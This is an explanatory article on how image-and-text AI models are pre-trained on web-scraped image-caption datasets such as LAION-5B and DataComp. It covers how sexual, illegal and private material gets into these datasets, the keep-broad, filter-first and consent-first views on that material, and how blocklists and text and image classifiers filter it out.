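# Training AI models on unlabelled web images and captions: filtering sexual and sensitive material, tracing the data, and the effect on bias

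## How captioned images are collected from the web

Image-and-text models are AI systems that learn how pictures relate to words. Some, such as Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, generate pictures from written descriptions, while others sort, search or describe pictures. They acquire most of their abilities in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. This dataset usually consists of pictures copied from the web, each paired with the text that accompanied it. It can contain billions of pairs, which nobody has checked one by one. Along with ordinary pictures, it includes pornography, illegal images, private documents and demeaning stereotypes. Developers and their critics disagree about what to do with such material, and when.

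### From hand-labelled pictures to web captions

For most of the 2010s, researchers had people label images. ImageNet, long the standard dataset for object recognition, pairs 1.2 million images with categories from a fixed list. For Microsoft's COCO dataset, people wrote five captions for each of about 330,000 images. This work is slow and expensive. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) also objected, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, that a model with a fixed list of categories needs new labelled data for each additional concept. The web already has raw text about images, which covers a much wider range of concepts.

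OpenAI trained its CLIP model on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP then classified ImageNet's pictures with 76.2% accuracy without training on ImageNet's labels. The best earlier result on that kind of test was 11.5%, according to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022).

The largest projects then gave up hand labelling for pre-training and used unannotated data, which no person has labelled or checked item by item. Google's ALIGN (2021) used more than a billion pairs and skipped most of the cleaning because its developers reasoned that costly curation keeps datasets small. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) summed up the belief behind this approach as "scale beats noise" and argued against it.

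### One picture's route into a dataset

Suppose a travel blogger posts a photograph of fishing boats. The page's code contains an image tag, which gives the address of the picture file. The tag may also contain alt text, a short description that screen-reader software reads aloud to blind visitors and browsers show if the picture fails to load. The blogger types "fishing boats in the harbour at dawn" as the alt text.

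Some weeks later the page enters the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot roughly every month. In 2022 a snapshot covered around 3 billion pages. The archive keeps the page's code but not the photograph, which stays on the blogger's server. LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, therefore began with text when it assembled LAION-5B. Its software searched Common Crawl's metadata files for image tags with alt text and copied each image's address and caption. Another program guessed each caption's language. Then roughly 300 small cloud computers downloaded the images, each processing 10,000 links in ten to fifteen minutes.

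LAION's software then cleaned the data by discarding captions of fewer than five characters, such as "boat", along with files under 5 kilobytes and redundant or potentially malicious images. CLIP scored how well each remaining caption fitted its picture, and the software discarded the pairs with low scores.

Each pair that passes becomes one row in a table, which records an identification number, the picture's web address, the caption, height and width, the CLIP score, and automated scores for watermarks and pornographic content. LAION released the table but not the pictures, so anyone who wants to train a model on them runs a program that downloads them from the listed addresses. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) reports that one machine with a fast connection can download 100 million images in 20 hours using LAION's own tool. A picture can go from a web page to a training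 set without anyone looking at it.

The caption is usually of lower quality than the image. People write alt text to help blind visitors follow a page or to add words that search engines will pick up, not to train AI models. Birhane and colleagues cite accessibility research that found even reputable, busy websites supply alt text for only about half of their images. In one analysis of 9.2 million tweets, just 0.1% had any. Where alt text exists, it may be a file name, a stereotype or an insult.

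Many captions that get through the cleaning describe little of the image. The first result in a search of LAION-5B for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset is a picture captioned "sun snow dog". *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), which presents a more recent dataset, includes a botanical diagram whose web caption begins "31.3 A typical plant body". That caption is fine for a textbook figure, but it leaves out the pink flower, the soil, the magnified root hairs and nearly everything else in the drawing.

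### How CLIP filtering works

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers) in the same mathematical space. CLIP is trained on batches of image-caption pairs. A batch of 1,000 pairs allows a million combinations of an image with a caption, and training adjusts both networks so that the 1,000 real combinations score higher than the 999,000 false ones. OpenAI has not released the 400 million pairs it used to train CLIP. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each query.

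The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, that is, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides that sum by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the boat photograph have the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, and compare three possible captions, each also of length 5:

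- "Fishing boats in the harbour at dawn", with the vector (4, 3), scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96.
- "Our summer trip, day 3", with (−3, 4), scores (−9 + 16) / 25 = 0.28.
- "IMG_2041", with (4, −3), scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

For LAION-400M, its first large dataset, LAION dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a cutoff its members chose by inspecting samples. For LAION-5B, they lowered the cutoff to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others, which they scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. The summer-trip caption would have failed the 0.3 cutoff but narrowly passed the 0.28 one. Real scores are far below the 0.96 in the toy example, so even the lower cutoffs removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs.

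For DataComp, a research competition in dataset design, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (*DATACOMP*, 2023) ranked their pool by CLIP score and found that keeping roughly the top 30% worked best.

They also tested the claim that "scale beats noise" by holding the training code and computing budget fixed and varying only the data. A model trained on their whole unfiltered pool of 12.8 billion pairs reached 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Applying LAION's English-language rule raised this to 75.5%, and keeping only the top-scoring 30% of pairs raised it to 76.4%. The best result, 79.2%, came from 1.4 billion pairs, about a tenth of the pool, that scored in the top 30% and also resembled ImageNet's own pictures. Part of that last gain is to be expected, since choosing pictures that look like ImageNet's will help on ImageNet. Averaged over 38 tests, the improvement over the unfiltered pool was smaller,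 from 0.621 to 0.663. When the researchers cut the pool at random, less data was always worse, so size does help when the pairs are of equal quality.

CLIP filters select images that match their captions, so a pornographic photograph with an accurate caption can pass as easily as any other. Keeping it out takes a separate explicit-image classifier, which scores how likely an image is to be pornographic. The CLIP score is also not a neutral measure of fit, because CLIP learned what counts as a good match from web data. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines whose pictures and captions this filtering removes.

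### The public datasets and the models that used them

| Dataset | Year | Starting material | Selection by CLIP score | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 2021 | Common Crawl, 2014–2021 | 0.3 or above | 414 million |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | about 50 billion pairs from Common Crawl | 0.28 or above for English, 0.26 for the rest | 5.85 billion |
| LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B | 2022 | as above | 0.28 or above | 2.32 billion |
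| CommonPool | 2023 | about 88 billion links from Common Crawl, 2014–2022 | none | 12.8 billion |
| DataComp-1B | 2023 | CommonPool | top 30%, if also similar to ImageNet | 1.4 billion |

DataComp's competitors choose their training data from a pool called CommonPool. To build it, Gadre and colleagues tried to download about 40 billion of their 88 billion candidates and got 16.8 billion image-caption pairs, since many links no longer led to a usable picture. They removed about 19% of these as unsafe, took out near-copies of the pictures in their tests, and drew 12.8 billion at random from what remained. They also blurred the faces that a detector found, although other details in a picture can also identify a person. Like LAION, they published links. Because the picture behind a link can change, they added a digital fingerprint for each image so that users can check that they have downloaded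 the same one.

Stable Diffusion, the first image generator of its quality that anyone could download and run, was trained on LAION-2B-en and two smaller subsets of LAION-5B, one of high-resolution images and one of attractive images. Google's Imagen used part of LAION-400M. OpenCLIP, the open reproduction of CLIP, used both LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended that LAION-5B in its current form be used only for academic research, and advised against using it in deployed systems without carefully examining the biases of the resulting models.

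Developers still collect images from the web, but they keep far fewer than they find. *WeLM-Image* (2026), Tencent's report on an image model for its WeChat app, describes cutting about 5 billion images from internal, internet, public and licensed sources to 0.6 billion. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports reducing roughly 10 billion image-text pairs from open datasets to 1.3 billion. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) lists professional photography platforms, web crawls and internal collections as its sources, with billions of images in total.

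LAION's links are also still in use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) takes part of its 137 million pairs from LAION-2B. So does MONET, which Aubin and colleagues reduced from 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million. They started with 2.1 billion LAION pairs and kept 46.3 million, about 2%. Most of the other images were too small or scored too low for visual appeal. Safety filters ran later on a merged pool of 121 million images and removed only about 2.5 million.

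The biggest change since 2022 is that developers now have other AI models look at each picture and write a fuller caption. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, finds this practice across the leading systems. The NVIDIA team rewrote captions for all its LAION images, but kept the original as an alternative where it had a high CLIP score. One reason to keep website text, according to Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), is that it contains names of plants and cartoon characters that machine-written captions often lack. No person checks the new captions one by one either, so the data is still unannotated.

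The largest American companies disclose less. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists publicly available information on the internet, material from partners, and data from users, human trainers and researchers as its sources. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* card, for a model from February 2026, refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* for the training data, and that card refers them to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. The last card lists public datasets, data from crawlers, licensed data, user data and AI-generated data. Google does not give proportions, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the pictures came from pages like the blogger's.

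### Nudity, pornography, illegal images and private information

Developers often put unwanted material under one label, NSFW, for "not safe for work". They do not mean the same thing by it. Alibaba's NSFW filter for Qwen-Image covers sexual, violent and otherwise offensive content. LAION reserved the label for pornographic and sexualised content and used a second classifier for the rest. The shares differ accordingly: LAION flagged 3% of the images in LAION-5B, while Gadre and colleagues flagged 19% of their downloads, counting unsafe text as well as unsafe images. (LAION had also run its CLIP filter first, so the two figures describe different pools.)

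Sexual and sensitive material includes at least four categories that need to be kept separate. Nudity means that a picture shows an uncovered body. Pornography is sexually explicit material made to arouse, and much of it is legal for adults in many countries. Illegal sexual images are defined by law. The most serious kind is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries, and many countries also forbid sharing an adult's intimate pictures without consent. Sensitive personal information may have nothing to do with sex. It includes scanned passports and hospital letters, and Article 9 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives special protection to information about matters such as health, religion, political opinions and sex life.

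The term "explicit material" is best kept for pornography and illegal sexual images, not nudity alone. "Sensitive material" is broader and also includes private information. OpenAI similarly uses one filtering process to reduce personal information and separate safety classifiers for harmful or sensitive content, including sexual content involving minors.

It is hard to say how much private information Common Crawl holds. Birhane and colleagues cite an audit in which a classifier placed 155 million of 1 billion Common Crawl addresses in the sensitive categories of Article 9 of the GDPR. But the classifier learned from a directory that sorts websites by topic, so it may count a page of public advice on diabetes as well as a patient's file. The figure is therefore a better guide to how much of the web deals with sensitive subjects than to how many people it exposes.

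A dermatologist's photograph of a rash on a patient's breast shows nudity but is not pornography. If the patient's face is visible or the caption gives a name, the photograph is also health information, and about as private as anything in the dataset. A filter for bare skin would delete it for the wrong reason, while a filter for pornography would rightly keep it but leave the patient's privacy unprotected.

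Titian's *Venus of Urbino*, a reclining nude of the 1530s, involves no living person's privacy and is legal in most places. Whether it counts as pornography depends on how much weight one gives to its purpose, since its first owner may well have wanted it partly for sexual pleasure. Most people today would call it art, but a developer who removes all nudity loses it, along with a good part of European painting.

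A mother's photograph of herself breastfeeding may show part of a breast but has no sexual content. It does show two identifiable people in a private moment, one of whom is too young to consent. If someone copies it to a fetish site and adds a sexual caption, the image file stays identical, but the image and caption together become pornographic. A classifier that receives only the image cannot distinguish the original from the copy. Consent cannot be determined from an image, and age often cannot be determined with certainty, yet the law depends on both.

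## Three views on what to do with the collected data

Most proposals for handling billions of unchecked pictures fall near one of three views. The keep-broad view is that developers should train on as much of the web as possible and deal with harms later, by correcting the finished model or blocking harmful outputs. The filter-first view is that they should collect from the web but remove harmful material before training. The consent-first view is that they should not scrape indiscriminately, and should build datasets from curated, documented and permitted pictures. Few people hold any of these views without exceptions. For instance, the researchers who made the best-known argument for the keep-broad view removed pornography from their own dataset.

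### Keep broad

In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, which introduced ALIGN, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) argued that scale makes up for noise. Careful cleaning had kept earlier image-text datasets to around 10 million pairs. The makers of one, Conceptual Captions, took captions from the web, threw out the poor ones and replaced names with general terms. This left about 3.3 million pairs, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of image-and-text models. Jia and colleagues followed the same method with much looser rules and got 1.8 billion.

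*From Pixels to Prompts* credits ALIGN with showing that noisy captions will do if there are enough of them. Captions that could accompany almost anything, such as "thumbnail for version as of 21" in ALIGN's training data, push the model in no particular direction, while thousands of photographs with "motorcycle" in the caption all push it the same way. Birhane and colleagues reject this argument, describing it as a hope that correct captions elsewhere will average out the wrong ones. The approach worked well enough for ALIGN to classify ImageNet's pictures with 76.4% accuracy, just ahead of CLIP, whose makers had chosen their data more carefully.

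But averaging only removes errors that differ from one another. Suppose 30% of the captions on pictures of women from some country are sexual. A model that sees a million of these pictures will learn the link more precisely than one that sees a thousand, but the share is still 30%. Birhane and colleagues found a pattern of this sort in LAION-400M. Of the captions containing "Desi", a word for South Asian people and things, 34% also had a term such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address.

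Jia and colleagues used "noise" to mean captions that do not fit their pictures. They removed pornographic images, very small images, and captions that more than ten images shared. Using "scale beats noise" to defend keeping pornography or slurs goes well beyond what they claimed or tested.

Research has weakened even the narrower claim about captions. *BLIP* (2022) called web captions "suboptimal" for learning and used one model trained to write new captions and another trained to discard captions, old or new, that did not match the picture. Gadre and colleagues later found that training on a well-chosen tenth of a pool can also work better than training on all of it. Supporters of breadth can accept both results, because rewriting a caption keeps the picture, and a tenth of 12.8 billion pairs is still more than a billion.

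Another argument for breadth is that it includes people and things that curators leave out. OpenAI's staff built CLIP's dataset from a list of concepts that appear often in English Wikipedia. For ALIGN, Jia and colleagues deliberately followed the "natural distribution" of pictures and captions on the web instead. A local dish or a regional wedding custom may be missing from a list of common concepts, but somebody has probably posted a photograph of it. However, people who post more are more heavily represented in web data. ALIGN's developers also kept only English captions, so their dataset followed the distribution of the English-language web.

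There is also a case for training models on harmful material so that they can recognise it. A system that checks uploads to a social network must be able to recognise pornography, and so must one that is meant to refuse requests for it. Some researchers go further and expect human-level AI to come from training on "all available data". Birhane and colleagues respond by asking how many images of rape a model should need to "understand" the world.

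The recognition argument is more convincing for models that sort pictures than for models that generate them. Even for sorting, a separate model can learn from the harmful pictures. OpenAI began training its filters for the image generator DALL·E 2 on a few hundred labelled examples of each unwanted category and a few hundred harmless ones, so that the generator would not have to learn from the unwanted pictures. Exposure may still make the main model easier to correct afterwards, but this would need to be tested.

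Supporters of breadth also point out that every filter imposes somebody's values. OpenAI began by writing down what counted as violent or sexual. Mistral AI, a French developer, uses classifiers to remove all nudity from its image data, partly to spare its staff from looking at sensitive material, according to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress report for the child-safety organisation Thorn. Such a rule excludes Titian's *Venus of Urbino* and images of breastfeeding mothers as well as pornography.

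Critics of raw web data share this worry. Birhane and colleagues warn that filters applied without careful attention to context are likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences". But not filtering is also a choice, because the developer then accepts whatever mix of material other people happened to post.

The last argument is that outsiders can inspect a dataset only if someone publishes it. Birhane and colleagues could search LAION-400M because LAION had released it, and they praised LAION for that even as they described the problems they found. They expected large companies' private datasets to have the same problems. This is a good reason to publish datasets, but not by itself a reason to make them broad. A developer can also publish a small, permitted dataset, and many of the broadest datasets are secret.

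### Filter first

OpenAI briefly stated the filter-first view in a 2022 post about DALL·E 2. Training data shapes what a model can do, so a model that has seen few explicit pictures will have trouble producing them. Without filtering, DALL·E 2 would have learned to make graphic or explicit images on request, and might have made them even when people asked for something innocent.

OpenAI also argued that it makes sense for a filter to remove too much rather than too little. Developers can use some additional training to teach a model what it missed when harmless pictures were wrongly removed, which is much easier than making it forget harmful pictures that were wrongly kept.

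Suppose a developer thinks keeping one harmful picture is nine times as bad as losing one harmless picture, and a classifier gives a picture a 10% chance of being harmful. The expected harm from keeping it is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and the expected harm from removing it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The developer should therefore remove every picture with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, even though most pictures just above that threshold are harmless. OpenAI's filters removed roughly 5% of its data, and most of what they removed did not break its rules. People who favour breadth can accept this reasoning but argue that the ratio should be lower than nine to one, because a harmful picture that slips through does much less harm if the model is easy to correct after training.

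An image generator can combine things that appear only separately in its training data, which is how it draws an astronaut on a horse. Thorn (2024) warns that a model trained on adult pornography and on ordinary photographs of children may combine them into abusive images, even if its training data contains no real ones. To prevent this, the developer has to remove legal material as well as illegal images, or at least keep pornography and photographs of children out of the same training set.

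This point is part of Safety by Design, a set of voluntary commitments Thorn drew up with another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, and a group of companies. Ten companies signed up in April 2024: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, Stability AI, Civitai and Metaphysic. Invoke joined in July. The companies promised to avoid training data with a known risk of containing CSAM, to detect and remove any they had, and to report confirmed cases to the authorities. For models that generate images, video or audio, they also promised to address the risk of mixing depictions of children with adult sexual content.

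The companies have handled training data quite differently, according to what they told Portnoff and Simpson about the period up to April 2025. Google compares images with digital fingerprints of known CSAM and also runs classifiers. In 2025 it found and reported several cases in datasets it was preparing for training. Anthropic, which did not make image generators, was still setting up fingerprint matching and had begun to run a general explicit-image filter on pictures from the web. Meta filters everything except datasets that people have fully reviewed and data from platforms that it judges to have adequate protections. OpenAI said only, in a single sentence, that it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content and reduces its use of personal data. Civitai and Invoke train no models of their own, so the promise about training data hardly applies to them.

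Thorn did not check any of this. Its own summary, *Safety by Design* (2025), acknowledges that general pornography filters can miss signs specific to child abuse and that more companies need a plan for models that combine concepts.

In 2026 the commitments are still voluntary. Thorn's *2025 Impact* counts 11 signatories, the same number as in July 2024, and its *2026 mid-year update* (2026), from August, mentions neither the commitments nor a second annual report. But other organisations have taken up the principles. Thorn and the UK's AI Security Institute have written a safety protocol that extends them. Runway, which makes video generators, is not among the 11, but McDowell (2026), in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, says the company's approach "closely aligns" with the principles.

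The engineers' association IEEE, which sets standards such as Wi-Fi, is also turning the principles into a recommended practice for the industry. Its working group voted in September 2025 to send a draft to ballot. The document was probably still a draft in August 2026, because IEEE's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* listed it without a year, unlike finished standards on the same page.

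### Consent first

Unlike supporters of the other two views, people who hold the consent-first view don't assume that developers may collect the pictures. The case of 80 Million Tiny Images shows why.

In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman described a dataset of 79,302,017 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. They took 75,062 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and used software to download the pictures that search engines returned for each noun. Nobody had checked which nouns were suitable labels for photographs of people.

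In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane audited image datasets, including Tiny Images, in *Large image datasets: A pyrrhic win for computer vision?* The labels in Tiny Images included "rape suspect" and "child molester", and nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with a racist slur for Black people, as VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported. There were also photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent.

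The creators apologised, permanently withdrew the dataset and asked other researchers to delete their copies. In a statement that The Next Web (2020) printed in part, they blamed the automatic use of WordNet's nouns. They did not try to repair the dataset because, they wrote, it was too large and its pictures were so small that they could be hard for people to recognise, so even checking them by hand would not guarantee that every problem was found.

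Deleting the slurs would not have satisfied Prabhu and Birhane. Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* quotes their objection that institutions "amass millions of images of people without consent and often for unstated purposes". On this view, the harm to the people in the pictures starts at collection. A woman whom someone photographed up her skirt has a complaint against a dataset that passes the picture on to every researcher who downloads it, even if no model ever produces anything like it. Removing the picture from the original website may not help her, because copies can survive on the servers of people she has never heard of.

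The same goes for private documents. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, found passport and credit card numbers in CommonPool. Someone who steals the downloaded pictures can read the numbers without an AI model. The company that lost the pictures would probably have no way to warn the cardholders.

Birhane and colleagues add an argument about who pays. LAION told its donors that $5,000 would add at least a billion pairs to its dataset. If a person looked at each of a billion pictures for one second, the work would take almost 278,000 hours, or about 140 working years. At $10 an hour, it would cost $2.8 million, more than 500 times as much as the collecting. Software is far cheaper than people, and the filter-first view depends on the software being good enough.

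Cleaning is slow even for a much smaller dataset with an experienced team. ImageNet, whose full version has fewer than 15 million images, came out in 2009, and its curators began correcting it only in 2019. They recommended dropping 2,674 of its 2,832 categories of people. In 2021 Google was still using the uncorrected version to train new models.

Much of the burden falls on people who did not collect the data. Birhane and colleagues went through LAION-400M away from their offices so that coworkers would not see the pictures, and they suffered nausea and headaches. LAION left it to people who had downloaded the dataset to remove personal data from their copies. Someone who wants a picture removed must first discover that it is in the dataset, then track down everyone who has used it.

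Hong and colleagues conclude that it is better to fix the "root" (the dataset) than the "leaves" (the models). People have downloaded CommonPool and related datasets more than two million times. Correcting the dataset helps every model later trained on it, rather than just one.

This argument supports filtering equally well, since a filter also works on the dataset. To support consent instead, Hong and colleagues further claim that no automatic cleaning can remove all personal information from a dataset of this size. They would rather have curators ask people for explicit agreement, collect no more than they need, respect websites that refuse scraping, and train models for narrow, stated purposes. They concede that even these measures may not remove all personal information.

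Requiring consent would also leave developers with far fewer pictures, which is a difficulty for the consent-first view. If Jia and colleagues are right about scale, models trained on permitted data alone will be worse at many things, including some that matter to the people the view is meant to protect. For example, a model that describes pictures to blind users is more useful if it was trained on a great variety of them.

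### Where the views overlap

Nobody defends keeping child abuse images, and the three views also overlap in other ways. For example, Birhane and Prabhu's work led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images in 2020, but a year later they and Emmanuel Kahembwe urged LAION to keep LAION-400M accessible, under a licence that would discourage use outside research.

They knew that withdrawing a dataset doesn't stop people using it. Other researchers had found that copies of three withdrawn datasets, including Tiny Images, were still circulating on file-sharing sites, and that scientists had used them in hundreds of papers since. Withdrawing LAION-400M would have made it harder to study and probably not much harder to misuse. This argument is similar to the case for openness made by those who want to keep datasets broad, though it comes from two of the strongest critics of indiscriminate collection.

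OpenAI also drew on the view that the data should be kept broad. Its filters removed pictures of women more often than pictures of men, so it gave some of the remaining images extra weight in training to bring the mix closer to that of the unfiltered web data.

Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, combines consent with filtering. Portnoff and Simpson report that it trains only on footage from the studios, which must get consent from everyone shown. People then review every item, and software separates sexual content from depictions of children. Metaphysic still needs the filter because an actor's consent does not stop a model from combining an adult love scene with a child from another film. Its method is hard to copy for a general image generator because most people in web photographs have no studio that could ask for their consent.

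Developers can also combine the views by applying them at different stages. They can license as much data as possible, filter the rest, correct the proportions that filtering changed, and test the finished model. The views conflict over pictures that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly permitted, which make up most of the web. The travel blogger's photograph of fishing boats is acceptable to everyone except a strict believer in consent, who would ask the blogger first. Of three developers who each follow one view, one would keep the breastfeeding photograph, another would lose it to a nudity filter, and the third would leave it out unless the mother agreed.

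### The questions that divide them

Evidence can settle much of the disagreement, and the table sets out what would follow from each answer. But evidence cannot settle the question of consent. Courts can decide what the law requires, but someone who thinks it is wrong to collect people's pictures without asking will not change their mind because the resulting model is accurate or fair.

| Question | If yes | If no |
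|---|---|---|
| Do filters catch nearly everything they are meant to catch? | Favours filter-first | Favours consent-first, or keep-broad if later correction works well |
| Does unfiltered data make models more biased? | Favours filter-first and consent-first | Favours keep-broad |
| Do filters remove some groups more than others? | Favours keep-broad, unless reweighting repairs the damage | Favours filter-first |
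| Can developers reliably correct a model after training? | Favours keep-broad | Favours filter-first |
| Can developers trace pictures to their owners and terms of use? | Makes consent-first practical for existing datasets | Leaves consent-first developers to start again with new data |
| Do developers need permission to use a picture that anyone can see online? | Favours consent-first | Leaves keep-broad and filter-first both open |

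## How explicit images and captions are filtered out

Developers usually begin with the checks that take the least computing power. Software compares web addresses and captions with lists of unwanted sites and words, then a text classifier scores the remaining captions, and an image classifier scores the pictures. Some developers also check the picture and caption together. The first two steps need only text, so developers can run them before downloading any pictures.

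### Blocked sites and words

A blocklist of websites removes everything from the listed sites, whatever the pictures show. A list of known pornography sites takes almost no computation to apply and removes little by mistake, but it misses the pornography that people post on blogs, forums and photo-sharing sites.

Developers also use domain lists to filter images for copyright. Aubin and colleagues removed 2.42 million images that came from listed domains, including those of stock-photo agencies such as Shutterstock and Getty. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), its EU disclosure for the FLUX 3 generator, mentions a US government list of "notorious markets" for piracy as one signal for excluding a website.

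Word lists filter images by checking their captions and web addresses for sexual terms. Birhane and colleagues used seven terms, including "porn", "adult", "sex" and "hot", to estimate how much of LAION-400M was pornographic. Such a list can catch the sexual caption on a copied breastfeeding photograph. But "hot" also matches a caption about a hot Desi curry, so their figure of 34% for captions containing "Desi" probably includes some captions about food. Software that looks for strings of letters instead of whole words will also find "hot" in "photo" and "sex" in "Essex".

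A word list also misses misspellings, words in languages its author did not think of, and explicit images with innocent captions. Birhane and colleagues meant their list only as a rough measure, and wrote that real filtering needs much more sophisticated techniques.

### Text classifiers and thresholds

A text classifier gives the whole caption a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be explicit. The developer picks a threshold, and the software removes every caption that scores above it. Recall is the share of explicit captions that the filter catches. Precision is the share of removed captions that are explicit.

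Suppose that four out of ten captions are explicit, and that the classifier gives them scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.15. The six harmless captions score 0.40, 0.25, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The results then depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Captions removed | Explicit captions among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
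| 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 100% | 57% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the share of explicit captions that the filter removes, but it also removes three harmless captions. One harmless caption scores 0.40 and one explicit caption scores only 0.15, so no threshold can remove every explicit caption and keep every harmless one, which would require a better classifier.

For DataComp's pool, Gadre and colleagues used the multilingual version of Detoxify, a model designed to recognise toxic comments. It scores each caption for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, attacks on someone's identity, insults, threats and sexual explicitness. If any of the seven scores exceeded 0.1, they discarded the image and its caption. They had no hand-labelled captions to measure recall with, so they chose the threshold by spot-checking a sample of a million captions. Even at 0.1, some explicit captions got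 through, and the model performed poorly on multilingual text, acronyms and innuendo.

A lower threshold would have removed much more of the data. At 0.01, Detoxify flagged 35% of the sample as insulting, up from 1.4%, and 33% as obscene, up from 0.8%. But the share it flagged as sexually explicit rose only from 1% to 2%. Gadre and colleagues used the same threshold for all seven scores. Judging by their figures, they could probably have set a stricter threshold for sexual captions alone and lost at most another 1% of the data, though they don't report how many of those extra captions were actually explicit.

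### Image classifiers

To filter explicit pictures, Gadre and colleagues trained a small neural network that takes a picture's CLIP vector and returns a score for explicitness. A small network was enough because their software already computes this vector for every picture, to score how well the caption fits. They trained the network on 682,000 images that LAION had used for its own classifier, roughly half of them explicit. On images held back from training, it was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 96.1% for LAION's classifier.

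That accuracy overstates how well the classifier would work on web pictures, because explicit pictures are much rarer on the web than in the training images. If 3,000 of 100,000 web pictures are explicit, and the classifier is right 97.4% of the time about both kinds, it will catch 2,922 explicit pictures and wrongly flag 2,522 harmless ones. Recall is then 97%, but precision is only 54%.

Detectors that catch nearly all explicit material can also flag a lot of harmless material. *DiffusionDB* (2022) presents a collection of pictures that people made with Stable Diffusion, along with their prompts. It compares the output of an existing image detector with hand labels for 5,000 of the pictures. The detector had 97% recall and 32% precision, so about two-thirds of the pictures it flagged were harmless. A text detector tested on 2,000 prompts had similar results, with 96% recall and 36% precision.

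To choose a threshold for their image classifier, Gadre and colleagues compared it with SafeSearch, Google's commercial detector, on 40,000 images. SafeSearch flagged 3.5% of them as adult content. Their classifier flagged 7.2% at a threshold of 0.3, 9.1% at 0.2 and 14.4% at 0.1. They chose 0.1 because it gave high recall when they treated Google's labels as correct. At that threshold, at least three-quarters of the images their classifier flagged were ones that SafeSearch had not flagged. The classifier probably accounts for most of the 19% of pairs they removed as unsafe.

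Another kind of image classifier detects particular body parts. NudeNet, a widely used example, draws a box around each one it finds and gives it a score. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of fast image generators, counts a picture as unsafe if NudeNet finds exposed buttocks, genitals, an anus or a female breast, but not if it finds only a man's bare chest. This kind of detector suits a developer who wants to remove all nudity, including paintings such as Titian's *Venus of Urbino*, but removing only pornography requires a classifier that assesses the whole scene.

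### How OpenAI trained its filters

A classifier needs examples to learn from, and explicit pictures are hard to find in a dataset that nobody has labelled. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI started with a written definition of each unwanted category and a few hundred labelled examples. It then used active learning, in which the half-trained classifier helps choose the pictures that people label next.

The first form of active learning reduced false alarms. OpenAI set the threshold so low that the classifier caught nearly 100% of the harmful images, along with many harmless ones, and had people label what it flagged. If the classifier mistook wrestling matches for sex, for example, the labellers would mark those images as harmless, and the next version would make the mistake less often. Most of the flagged images were harmless, so the labellers also saw fewer disturbing ones. But this method cannot find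 harmful images that the classifier misses, because nobody looks at the images it does not flag.

To find out which harmful images the classifier tended to pass as harmless, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, each on a different part of the labelled images, and tested each version on the part it had not seen. Software then searched the unlabelled dataset for the pictures most similar to each missed image, and people labelled the results. If the classifier often missed black-and-white nudes, the search would return more black-and-white photographs, some of them nudes, for it to learn from. On OpenAI's computers, a round of training and searching took minutes.

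The search has to start from a harmful picture that someone has already labelled. If the labelled set contains no sexual cartoons, the search is unlikely to find any.

Finally, OpenAI ran the classifiers over the whole dataset. They set the threshold to risk removing harmless material rather than miss unwanted material, so most of the 5% they removed was harmless. To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The copy trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit or graphic material when asked for it. OpenAI did not publish figures for the difference.

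OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes loosening the broad filters for sexual and violent images and adding narrower ones for particularly important kinds, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. (OpenAI calls this "lowering" the threshold, but with scores like those in the table above, loosening a filter means raising its threshold.) The looser filters left more data for training and removed fewer harmless pictures of women.

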